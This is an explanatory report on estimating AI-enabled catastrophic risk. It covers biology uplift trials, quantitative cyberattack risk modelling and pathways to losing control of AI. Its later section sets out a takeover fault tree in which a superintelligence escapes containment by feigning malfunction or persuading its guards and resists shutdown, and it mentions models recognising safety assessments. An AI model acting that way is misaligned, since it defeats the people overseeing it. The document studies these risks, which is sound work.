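In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer a different explanation for some of the failures, which at first seemed to show that reading instructions can't replace practice. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, a policy research institute, they reviewed the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks for one task, which began with a choice the participants could make entirely at a computer.

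Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials and 12 finished the task. According to the notebooks, only 29 people took an approach that could have worked. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having made the right choice, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle, but many had requested both right and wrong items and then used the wrong ones.

So 31 of the 48 people who failed after requesting materials had gone wrong before their laboratory skill could matter. Among those with a workable approach, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 12 of 56 (21%) on the original count. The 41% may be too high an estimate of how often everyone else would succeed with a workable approach, because the people who chose one may also have been better in the laboratory.

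Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, but that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better. That removes one of the obstacles from the 2025 trial, but only another laboratory trial could show how many more people would finish.

### What developers report about newer models

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and the tests it went through. Some developers also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say they will add safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that, as of June 2025, OpenAI's models had not yet reached its "high" level of biological risk, but the company expected its upcoming models to do so.

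When Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it was already treating several models as past its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic calls its judgment that these models are past the threshold conservative, because it is hard to be sure. The second threshold is for new weapons, and a model passes it if it can stand in for one of the few leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not do this.

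The evidence for that conclusion comes mostly from experts who worked with the model. The biologists gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given a model the top score. Some of the model's dose figures were guesses, and it overstated what its designs could achieve. Users who knew enough to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans.

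AI may help trained biologists more than novices. In controlled trials that Anthropic reported in April 2026, biologists with Claude Mythos Preview did better than those with only the internet, but nobody produced a fully workable protocol. In the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

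The newest results, from November 2026, are for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them from the model's system card. In a planning exercise, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have done the task in 16 hours without the model, though people can misjudge what they could have done without a tool. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The comparable estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

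Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the second threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have changed its mind. Without such a number, outsiders can't easily tell whether each small improvement is bringing the models close to the threshold.

### Is knowledge still the bottleneck?

Some researchers think that a lack of knowledge stopped most would-be attackers, and that AI is removing this obstacle. Others think that a lack of practical skill and materials still stops them. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to biological weapons", 2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider the current safeguards sufficient.

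Much of the argument is about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from experience and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term lumps together very different skills. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They consider this expert judgment a real barrier, but they think the simplest path to harm needs only the basic skills, which are common. In 2022, for example, students in the United States earned about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences.

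Most of those students had teachers and classmates, which a secretive attacker would not have. The laboratory trial is better evidence because its participants worked alone, and its results partly support both sides. More than half of those with only the internet finished one of the core tasks, although Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard for people without hands-on training. But only about 1 in 20 participants finished all three, even with free materials and an equipped laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

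The reanalysis suggests that knowledge matters more than it had seemed, since bad advice explains some of the failures that had looked like clumsiness. SecureBio, which works to prevent biological attacks, contributed to the reanalysis, the article by Jia and colleagues, and the computer-based study. That is a reason to want an independent repeat, though the counts from the notebooks are hard to dispute. On the whole, AI has weakened the knowledge barrier a great deal at the planning stage and probably somewhat at the production stage. None of these trials tested how AI affects the materials barrier, because no participant had to obtain anything from a real supplier.

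How much a model's help matters also depends on who the attacker is. A trained biologist needs much less help than a novice, but there are far more novices. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot for worrying biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). If scientists are more likely than novices to attack, researchers who run trials with undergraduates are testing the wrong people.

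### Barriers along the path

Laboratories often order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Before filling an order, a company can compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous germs and check that the customer is a genuine laboratory. This screening is a barrier at the materials stage, and it doesn't depend on which AI model the customer used. But it wouldn't have stopped the anthrax letters, because the perpetrator didn't need to order DNA. It also fails if an attacker can find a company that doesn't check. Gounder points to gaps in American screening rules, and model developers won't be solely responsible for closing them.

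A capable model might also help someone get an order past the screening. Anthropic tests its models for this ability, so a developer can at least find out whether its own model weakens a safeguard that other companies maintain.

Developers have their own barriers at the planning and production stages. Anthropic filters out dangerous requests as they come in. It also sells its strongest model in two versions, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations in fields such as biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

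Strict filters also block requests from honest biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed the model's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. Anthropic kept the blocks on fields such as virology and toxicology. Developers also can't filter their rivals' models. Some developers publish models that anyone can download, and users can cheaply retrain these to stop refusing requests.

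The last barrier is the public health response, which can limit the harm from any outbreak, whether deliberate, accidental or natural. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), Katelyn Jetelina writes that AI is changing both public health work and outbreak surveillance systems. AI could therefore help contain an attack as well as help someone carry it out.

### How much does AI add to the yearly risk?

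Researchers ask people to estimate the rate of AI-assisted biological attacks because there is no record of such attacks from which to calculate it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). They asked for the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The outbreak could result from an attack or from an accident, such as a laboratory leak.

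The median answer was 0.3%. The respondents also predicted the results of the laboratory trial, and most expected AI to help much more than it did. Their median forecast was that 27% of people with AI would finish the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%. After 65 of the respondents learned the results, their median answer about the outbreak fell to 0.2%.

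Parry and colleagues also asked how the risk would change if a future trial found more uplift:

| Novices with AI who finish the core tasks | Median probability of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Five times as much success in the laboratory only slightly more than doubles the risk. This may be because a novice's success in the laboratory is only one part of a larger risk. Suppose that 0.2 percentage points of the original 0.3% risk come from accidents, governments and trained scientists, and only 0.1 comes from novices with AI. If the novices' share grows fivefold, the total is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7%. If it grows tenfold, the total is 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%. Parry and colleagues did not ask for this breakdown, so it is only one reading of the numbers.

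Respondents disagreed widely around these medians. In the first survey, a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and another quarter were at or above 1%, which is 200 times as much. The range narrowed considerably after respondents saw the trial results and one another's forecasts. They gave these answers before the strongest models of 2026 came out and before anyone had reanalysed the notebooks, so the fall from 0.3% to 0.2% may have been premature. As in the Delphi survey, each person gave one number for a whole path, so the answers don't show whether they disagreed about the attackers, the help from AI or the screening.

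## Can each step be given a probability? The case of cyberattacks

Researchers can estimate the probability of each step separately and use these estimates to calculate the probability of the whole path, instead of asking forecasters for a single number. Cyberattacks are a good test case because they are common, police forces and security companies publish figures on them, and specialists have already divided them into standard steps.

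SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, led one of the first detailed attempts to give each step a probability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

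### The steps of an attack

The path leads from a model's hacking ability, through an attack, to harm. The harm can be financial, physical or psychological, but Murray and colleagues express all of it in US dollars to compare different kinds of attack.

For the steps in between, they use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers have done in real cases. It lists 14 "tactics", which are the aims an attacker may pursue along the way. They fall roughly into five groups:

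| Stage | Tactics | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Reconnaissance, resource development | Learn about the target and get hold of tools |
| Getting in | Initial access, execution, persistence | Enter a computer, run code on it and stay there |
| Gaining control | Privilege escalation, defence evasion, credential access | Get an administrator's powers, avoid notice and steal passwords |
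| Exploring | Discovery, lateral movement | Find out what is on the network and move to other computers |
| Finishing | Collection, command and control, exfiltration, impact | Gather data, direct the malware from outside, copy the data out, and lock or destroy systems |

Few attacks need all 14 tactics, and an attacker may return to the same one several times. A swindler who changes the bank details on an invoice doesn't have to move from one computer to another, but a ransomware gang usually does. The gang might break in through a flaw in a company's website, take over the network, copy the files and encrypt the originals. It can then demand money both for unlocking the files and for not publishing them, which is known as double extortion.

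An attack tree is the cybersecurity counterpart of a fault tree. Murray and colleagues decided against drawing one for a typical company's network because networks differ so much and there is little data on any particular design. The 14 tactics are vaguer than an attack tree, but they fit almost any target.

### From steps to a yearly total

The calculation has four factors:

**Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that every step succeeds × damage per success**

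The chance that every step succeeds is the product of the chances at each step, provided each one assumes that the earlier steps have worked. Here is an invented example, with ransomware gangs and an attack of five steps:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of success at each step | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance that all five steps succeed | 0.031 | 0.078 |
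| Successful attacks a year | About 63 | About 156 |
| Damage per success | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected yearly harm | $25 million | $62 million |

AI makes each step only a fifth more likely to succeed, but the harm grows about two and a half times, because 1.2 to the fifth power is 2.49. Small improvements at every step can therefore increase harm more than a large improvement at a single step. If AI also saved each gang enough time to make 15 attempts a year instead of 10, the harm would rise to $93 million.

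The model's developer could prevent at most $37 million of the $62 million in harm, because the gangs were already doing $25 million of damage without AI. If its safeguards kept four in five gangs from using the model, and those gangs continued without AI, the harm would be about $32 million. If the targets instead halved the chance of success at one step, for example by repairing software flaws faster, the harm would fall to $31 million. This would work against every gang, whichever model it used. Halving the chance of success at a second step as well would bring the harm below the original $25 million.

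Each factor depends on several parties:

| Factor | What the model developer can do | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Close the accounts of criminals it identifies | Arrests, and whether criminal networks admit newcomers |
| Attempts per attacker | Look out for misuse on a large scale | Attackers' fear of getting caught |
| Chance of success at each step | Train the model to refuse, and filter its answers | How quickly targets repair flaws and notice intruders |
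| Damage per success | Very little | Targets' backups, and how much ransom they can afford |

Murray and colleagues assume in their own estimates that attackers can fully use the AI's dangerous abilities, since people still find ways round safeguards or modify models that anyone can download. They suggest that later versions could multiply the estimates by the probability that an attacker gets such access. They also leave out any new defences that targets might adopt in response. Both simplifications raise the estimates.

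### Where the numbers come from

The method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each scenario down into the factors of the formula.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose tests that measure what an AI system can do.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if AI could pass harder and harder tests.
6. Combine the answers into a total, with a range of uncertainty.

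A scenario is a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues count 560 combinations in their example lists. They keep the ones that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI, and have security specialists check the selection.

The baseline comes from police and industry statistics, past cases and reviewers' judgement. For a ransomware gang that attacks a small company, the most likely values include 60% for getting in, 50% for running the gang's code, 70% for gaining administrator privileges, 65% for moving through the network and 80% for the final encryption. The product of these five is about 11%. The 50% estimate has a range of 20% to 90% and a note that the "source material is weak".

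To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, Murray and colleagues replaced three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario with false ones and wrote plausible reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. They had raised the probability for running the gang's code from 50% to 85%, for example, and the reviewer proposed 60%. This is encouraging, but the reviewer knew that some of the numbers might be false and so had a reason to look for them.

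The tests in step four are benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. Murray and colleagues chose Cybench, which consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty, using the fastest human team's time for Cybench.

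Experts then estimated, for example, how likely a gang is to get into a small company's network if it has an AI system that can reliably solve a certain task but none harder. For each estimate they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. This was a Delphi study with two rounds and a group discussion in between.

This takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered a single scenario, ransomware against small companies. It had ten factors and five difficulty levels, so each expert had to make 50 such estimates per round.

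For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave the estimates by playing five different security specialists. On the one scenario that both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Because these differences multiply, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in total harm, sometimes more than ten times as large.

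### Combining the guesses

An expert's range has to become something a computer can calculate with. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that is high over the values the expert finds plausible and low over the others. It can lean to either side, and it never allows a probability above 1. For quantities they use a stretched version of the same curve, with a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its average is:

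**average = (a + 4m + b) / 6**

Suppose an expert thinks there are most likely 200 gangs, but there could be as few as 100 or as many as 600. The weighted average is (100 + 4 × 200 + 600) / 6 = 250. This is higher than the best guess because the expert's high estimate is further from 200 than the low estimate is.

The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. In each round, the computer picks a random value for every factor from the curves, multiplies the values and records the resulting harm. After many rounds, the results show how likely different totals are, given what the experts believe. All the values in a round come from the same expert, because an expert who is pessimistic about the number of gangs may also be pessimistic about the damage, and mixing experts within a round would hide that link.

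A developer or regulator could then say, for example, "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that the expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion". They could compare this estimate with a limit they had set in advance, as aviation authorities do. The American aviation regulator requires that failures which would bring down an airliner occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

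### What the nine scenarios showed

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with the best AI of October 2025, which could solve about half of the tasks in Cybench and an eighth of those in BountyBench:

| Attacker | Attack | Expected yearly harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur | Diverting a company's invoice payments | Up, by more than in any other scenario |
| One to three criminals | Stealing data with bought passwords, then extortion | Up |
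| One to three criminals | Tricking employees to get passwords for sale | Up |
| A crime syndicate | Flooding a bank's systems with traffic | Up |
| A gang of about ten | Ransomware against a small company | Up |
| A gang of about ten | Ransomware against a large company | Down |
| A leading state-level group | Blackout at a regional power company | Up |
| A leading state-level group | Blackout at a major power company | Up |
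| A top state unit | Stealing designs from a weapons maker | Down |

They also estimated the harm if AI could solve every task in both benchmarks, and it was considerably higher than with the AI of 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so the table's estimates are probably out of date.

The two falls are at least partly a product of the method. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. In the example of the gangs, narrowing the range from 100–600 to 150–250 lowers the average by a fifth, from 250 to 200, even though the best guess is still 200 and nobody has argued that AI reduces the number of gangs.

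In some scenarios, the increase came mainly from AI raising the chance of success, and in others from AI raising the number of attackers or the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest cause, since the simulated experts expected criminals to limit their attacks to avoid the police. AI helped most with the steps of getting in, running code and doing the final damage.

The human experts' discussion shows why the number of attackers is hard to predict. Some said that the main obstacle for a would-be ransomware criminal is joining an established gang. One gang, LockBit, used to ask new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, which a chatbot can't provide. Other experts expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code. The first group replied that victims are less likely to pay an attacker they have never heard of.

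Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the tenfold gap between the human and simulated experts' estimates is a good reason to follow that advice. Their findings on the direction of AI's effects are more useful, especially that AI can raise both the number and the quality of attacks.

### When one success makes the next more likely

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of the whole attack only if each one assumes the earlier steps succeeded. If an attack has five independent steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, the whole attack has a 0.031 chance. But if half the gangs succeed at every step and the other half fail at every step, the average success rate for each step is still 0.5, and the whole attack also has a 0.5 chance, sixteen times as high.

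Real attackers are somewhere in between. If half the gangs are skilled and succeed at each step 80% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and succeed 20% of the time, the average for each step is again 0.5. The chance of a complete attack is (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) / 2, or 0.16, about five times the figure for independent steps. Almost all the successful attacks come from the skilled gangs.

AI is likely to link the steps in the same way. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. They write that most current risk models treat such factors as independent, and that this is rarely justified. Their paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance.

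Murray and colleagues deal with part of the problem by asking experts for the chance of each step, assuming the previous one succeeded. In the example with two kinds of gang, the right answer is 0.5 for the first step but 0.68 for the second, because a gang that got through the first step is probably a skilled one. By the fifth step it is 0.80. Multiplying the probabilities for all the steps gives the correct overall figure of 0.16. But this method requires experts to keep revising their estimate of which kind of gang is left, and some of them struggled with easier instructions. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing it.

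The factors still depend on one another. If attacks succeed more often, more criminals will want to try, but Murray and colleagues do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success. They give up some realism to keep the calculation manageable, because somebody would have to estimate the relationship between each pair of quantities that might be related. Five quantities form ten pairs, and ten quantities form 45.

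### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of such relationships. Each box, or node, stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. Every node has a table with its probability for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

An invented network with two nodes is enough to show how it works. There is a 30% chance that a certain gang has a capable AI model. With the model, the gang gets into a company's network 60% of the time, and without it 20% of the time. The overall chance of a break-in is:

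**0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32**

Suppose an investigator then discovers that the gang did break in. Of the 0.32 probability of a break-in, 0.18 came from the case in which the gang had the model, so the chance that it had the model rises from 30% to 0.18 / 0.32, or 56%. Analysts can do the same with a network of many nodes, calculating the probability of effects from their causes and revising the probability of the causes when they get new evidence about the effects.

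Murray and colleagues run their calculations on a fairly simple network of this kind. The benchmark score is a node with arrows to the steps and the other factors, so a better score can change all of them together. An analyst could add a node for the attacker's skill in the same way.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) want to use larger networks to set limits. They reviewed the capability thresholds that AI companies have published and found most of them too vague to enforce. Microsoft's, for example, depends on whether a model gives attackers a "meaningful uplift", and Google's on whether the uplift is "sufficient". A few are more precise. The AI company Magic based its threshold partly on a tenfold fall in the cost for an expert attacker to discover new flaws or break critical infrastructure.

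Most of these thresholds also concern only what the model can do. Jackson and colleagues propose a network with nodes for the model's abilities, the attackers' behaviour and the targets' defences, all leading to a final node with states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". Analysts would update the network with each new test result or report of a real attack. A probability of "intolerable" above an agreed level could trigger a response such as an audit or a pause in the model's release. Analysts could also change one node at a time to see which new ability would raise the risk most, or which defence would lower it most.

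In such a network, the risk could exceed the limit without any change to the AI model, for instance if hospitals stopped updating their software. The network therefore describes the risk better than a test score does, but a developer could exceed its limit because somebody else was negligent.

One limit of the proposal is the size of the tables. A node that depends on three yes-or-no causes needs a table with eight rows, but one that depends on ten needs 1,024 rows, many of which would have no data. Jackson and colleagues therefore expect to start with small networks for a few important thresholds.

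The arrows in an ordinary Bayesian network also can't form a loop, but cyberattacks and defences often do. Attackers find a flaw, defenders repair it, and the attackers look for another, sometimes within hours. Analysts can represent this cycle with separate nodes for Monday's attack, Tuesday's defence and Wednesday's attack, but then they have to estimate many more probabilities. Otherwise the network shows only one point in time, and someone has to keep redrawing it as attacks and defences change.

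Jackson and colleagues point to fields where Bayesian networks have helped despite scarce data, such as ship collisions and chain reactions in industrial plants. These precedents are more useful for rare accidents than for crime, because criminals can study a defender's risk model and adapt to it. No network can calculate which level of risk is intolerable. As Jackson and colleagues say, society has to decide that, and the people who would suffer from an attack usually have little influence on the decision.

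### Would one overall guess be better?

Dividing an attack into steps can make it look rarer than it is. If an expert is unsure about every step and answers "about half" each time, multiplying the answers gives a probability of 0.031 for five steps and 0.001 for ten, even though the analyst has only described the same attack in more detail.

To limit this effect, Murray and colleagues include only steps the attack needs, and count nearly certain ones as certain. They also allow for alternative routes. If a gang can try two independent ways in, each with a 0.5 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. A route that nobody thought of still adds nothing to the estimate. Analysts can include an allowance for unknown routes, but Murray and colleagues left it out for simplicity.

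An experienced security specialist may know roughly how often small companies fall victim to ransomware without knowing how often gangs fail at each step. An overall guess draws on that experience, including attack routes nobody has written down. Murray and colleagues accept this argument. They stop dividing a step when there is data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds. They also warn that when experts estimate very small steps, each expert may have a different method of attack in mind, so the combined result may not describe any attack that could really happen.

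The case for steps is that they show where people disagree. In the ransomware scenario, one of the biggest disputes was about the last stage, when the gang tries to make the victim pay. Some experts thought that an AI system good at hacking would also be persuasive in negotiations, while others thought that newer models could be excellent at code and no better at writing threats. Researchers could settle that with an experiment. If the experts had given only totals, nobody would have known that this was the question. For choosing a barrier, I would therefore want the steps, and for the size of the total an overall guess as a check on the product. — 

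### What the total leaves out

Nine scenarios can't cover all cyberattacks. At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, participants suggested that many current estimates may in effect be lower bounds, because they add up only the scenarios someone chose to study. A lower bound can still help a hospital decide which defence to buy first, but it can't show that a model is safe to release, because the danger may lie in a scenario the estimate leaves out.

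The sum is a lower bound only if the estimates for the chosen scenarios are not too high, and they might be, given how wide the ranges are. Leaving out scenarios lowers the total, but assuming that every attacker has full access to AI raises it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

New kinds of attack are especially hard to estimate. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. Experts would have to estimate the number of such attacks without any past cases, which is much harder than judging how much AI would increase an existing number.

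Averages can also hide rare disasters. Suppose that 99 attacks cost $100,000 each and the hundredth costs $100 million. The average is about $1.1 million, eleven times the damage of a typical attack, so an expert who pictures a typical attack will miss most of the harm. Murray and colleagues recommend estimating such extreme cases separately.

The workshop participants broadly agreed that the field needs several different risk models rather than one. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage but both predict that better backups would prevent more of it than better chatbot filters. That shared prediction would be useful even if both estimates were wrong.

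### Can anyone check the answer?

There are no records of catastrophic attacks with AI to check forecasts against, whereas flood insurers can check theirs against records of past floods. Even the records of ordinary cyberattacks are poor. Criminals don't report failed attacks, and many companies don't disclose break-ins because they want to protect their reputation. The databases that track software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped to find them. As attackers start to use AI routinely, it will also become harder to measure what they could have done without it.

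Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' estimates stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other when they worked from two different benchmarks. The estimates are therefore consistent, but they could still be wrong. Asking a language model how dangerous language models are is also somewhat circular, particularly if later models can recognise that they are taking part in a safety assessment.

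Researchers can check some estimates by predicting the result of a controlled trial before it takes place, as the forecasters did for the laboratory trial in biology. They can also test predictions about crime. For example, one of the ransomware scenarios implies that when AI can solve every task in BountyBench, each gang will carry out many more double-extortion attacks, enough for security companies to notice. If AI reaches that level and the companies see no increase, something in the scenario is wrong. A prediction that attacks will increase "significantly" would be much harder to disprove. Even so, AI and criminals' habits are changing at the same time, so it may be hard to tell which caused an increase.

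Jackson and colleagues recount two attacks from 2025 that Anthropic investigated, which offer a first rough test. Early that year, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a single month. The agent searched for weak points, broke into networks, stole data and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. In November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to spy on government agencies and technology companies. The AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work by itself.

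The extortion case fits the finding that AI can help less skilled attackers. But 17 targets in a month is a lot for one person, which casts some doubt on the simulated experts' view that the number of attempts matters less than other factors. The spying case casts more doubt on their views, because they expected the AI of 2025 to hinder a top state unit more than help it, yet a state-sponsored group relied on it for most of an operation. The comparison is inexact, since the scenario involved a different kind of target and the group may not rank as a top unit.

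Neither case gives a probability for any step. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how many organisations the attackers tried and failed to break into, and how often similar attackers succeed without AI. Anthropic can see how people misuse its own models, but not how they misuse other companies' models. A shared record of failed attacks and the tools the attackers used would probably improve the estimates more than another round of expert guesses.

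## How could people lose control of AI, suddenly or gradually?

People could lose control of AI without anybody intending harm, whereas in a biological attack or a cyberattack, somebody deliberately uses AI to do harm. Researchers describe two ways this loss of control could happen, and both begin with AI that can do much of what people do. In the sudden version, one very capable system takes actions that people can't reverse. In the gradual version, useful systems spread through the economy and government until people have little say in either, even though every system does what its owner wants.

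Chin fills in the usual three slots for both:

| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A superintelligent AI | AIs with general capabilities |
| Event | The AI creates biological weapons and builds drones | AI displaces human labour |
| Harm | Human extinction | People lose their autonomy |

The displacement of labour stretches the word "event", since it would take years and nobody could name the day on which it happened.

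### Six conditions for a takeover

A system is misaligned if it pursues goals its makers didn't intend, even if those goals sound harmless. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) cites the example of an AI whose only goal is to play good chess, and which hoards the world's resources to get better at it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains the two ideas behind such examples. One is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a brilliant system could have a foolish goal. The other is that very different goals call for the same early steps, such as getting more resources and preventing people from switching the system off.

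Barrett and Baum trace the path in five steps. People build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own hardware or software. It produces a better version of itself, which produces a better one still, in a process they call takeoff. The result is a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than people in all respects. The superintelligence gains a large enough advantage to dominate the world, then uses it in a way that causes a global catastrophe.

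They drew this path as a fault tree, with the catastrophe as the top event. Six conditions must all hold:

| Condition | What could break it |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence | A physical or practical limit that nobody can get past |
| Somebody builds a seed AI | Review boards that stop risky projects or cut off their money |
| Containment fails | Limits on takeoff, confinement of the system, or other AIs that keep it in check |
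| People fail to make its goals safe | Research on AI safety |
| The AI doesn't make its own goals safe | Very intelligent systems might turn out to be cooperative |
| Nothing deters the AI | A threat that makes the catastrophe a bad bargain for it |

These six conditions form a single minimal cut set, so preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe. But people can't do much about whether superintelligence is possible or whether an AI would correct its own goals. Deterrence is unlikely to work either, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that nothing could deter a system that already dominates the world. The other three conditions are whether the seed AI is built, whether it is contained and what goals it has, and these depend largely on its developer.

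The six conditions are probably linked, like the steps of a cyberattack. A system clever enough to dominate the world would probably be clever enough to escape containment, for instance by pretending to malfunction or by talking its guards into letting it out. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because many of the quantities were too uncertain.

Even the logic is uncertain in places. Containment includes limits that prevent a takeoff and measures that confine a superintelligence once it exists. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either kind fails, but in the next sentence they write that both must fail. The second version must be correct, because a superintelligence that stays confined can't dominate anything, even if nobody limited its takeoff. If each kind has an independent 50% chance of failing, containment fails 25% of the time if both must fail and 75% of the time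 if one failure is enough.

Barrett and Baum list three approaches to making the system's goals safe: proving mathematically before launch that they will be safe, training the system towards safe goals while it improves, and any other approach. Each could fail in five ways. People might not try it, the theory might be wrong, somebody might carry it out badly, an adversary might interfere, or something else might go wrong. Each failure could happen before or during takeoff, which makes 30 entries in the tree (3 × 5 × 2). In another version of this branch, Barrett and Baum label two gates "AND/OR?" because they couldn't tell whether people would need one safety measure or several.

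### What has changed since 2016

The seed AI has become much less hypothetical. Barrett and Baum list possible kinds, including a digital copy of a human brain and a system that is worse than people at most things but very good at programming and AI research. Today's coding agents look more like the second. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much these agents speed up the development of new models.

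According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, the models would have improved only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

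The estimate depends on which models METR counts. With models from all developers, the rate was only 1.4 times the earlier one. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier progress looked smaller than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't easily judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

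*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process that drives a takeoff. Mowshowitz extends the trend to suggest that full self-improvement could be less than a year away, but one year of data is weak support for that projection. METR measured a company in which people and AI improve the next model together, which is closer to what Barrett and Baum call a soft takeoff, one slow enough for people to intervene.

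People can intervene in time only if they notice how far AI capabilities have advanced. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

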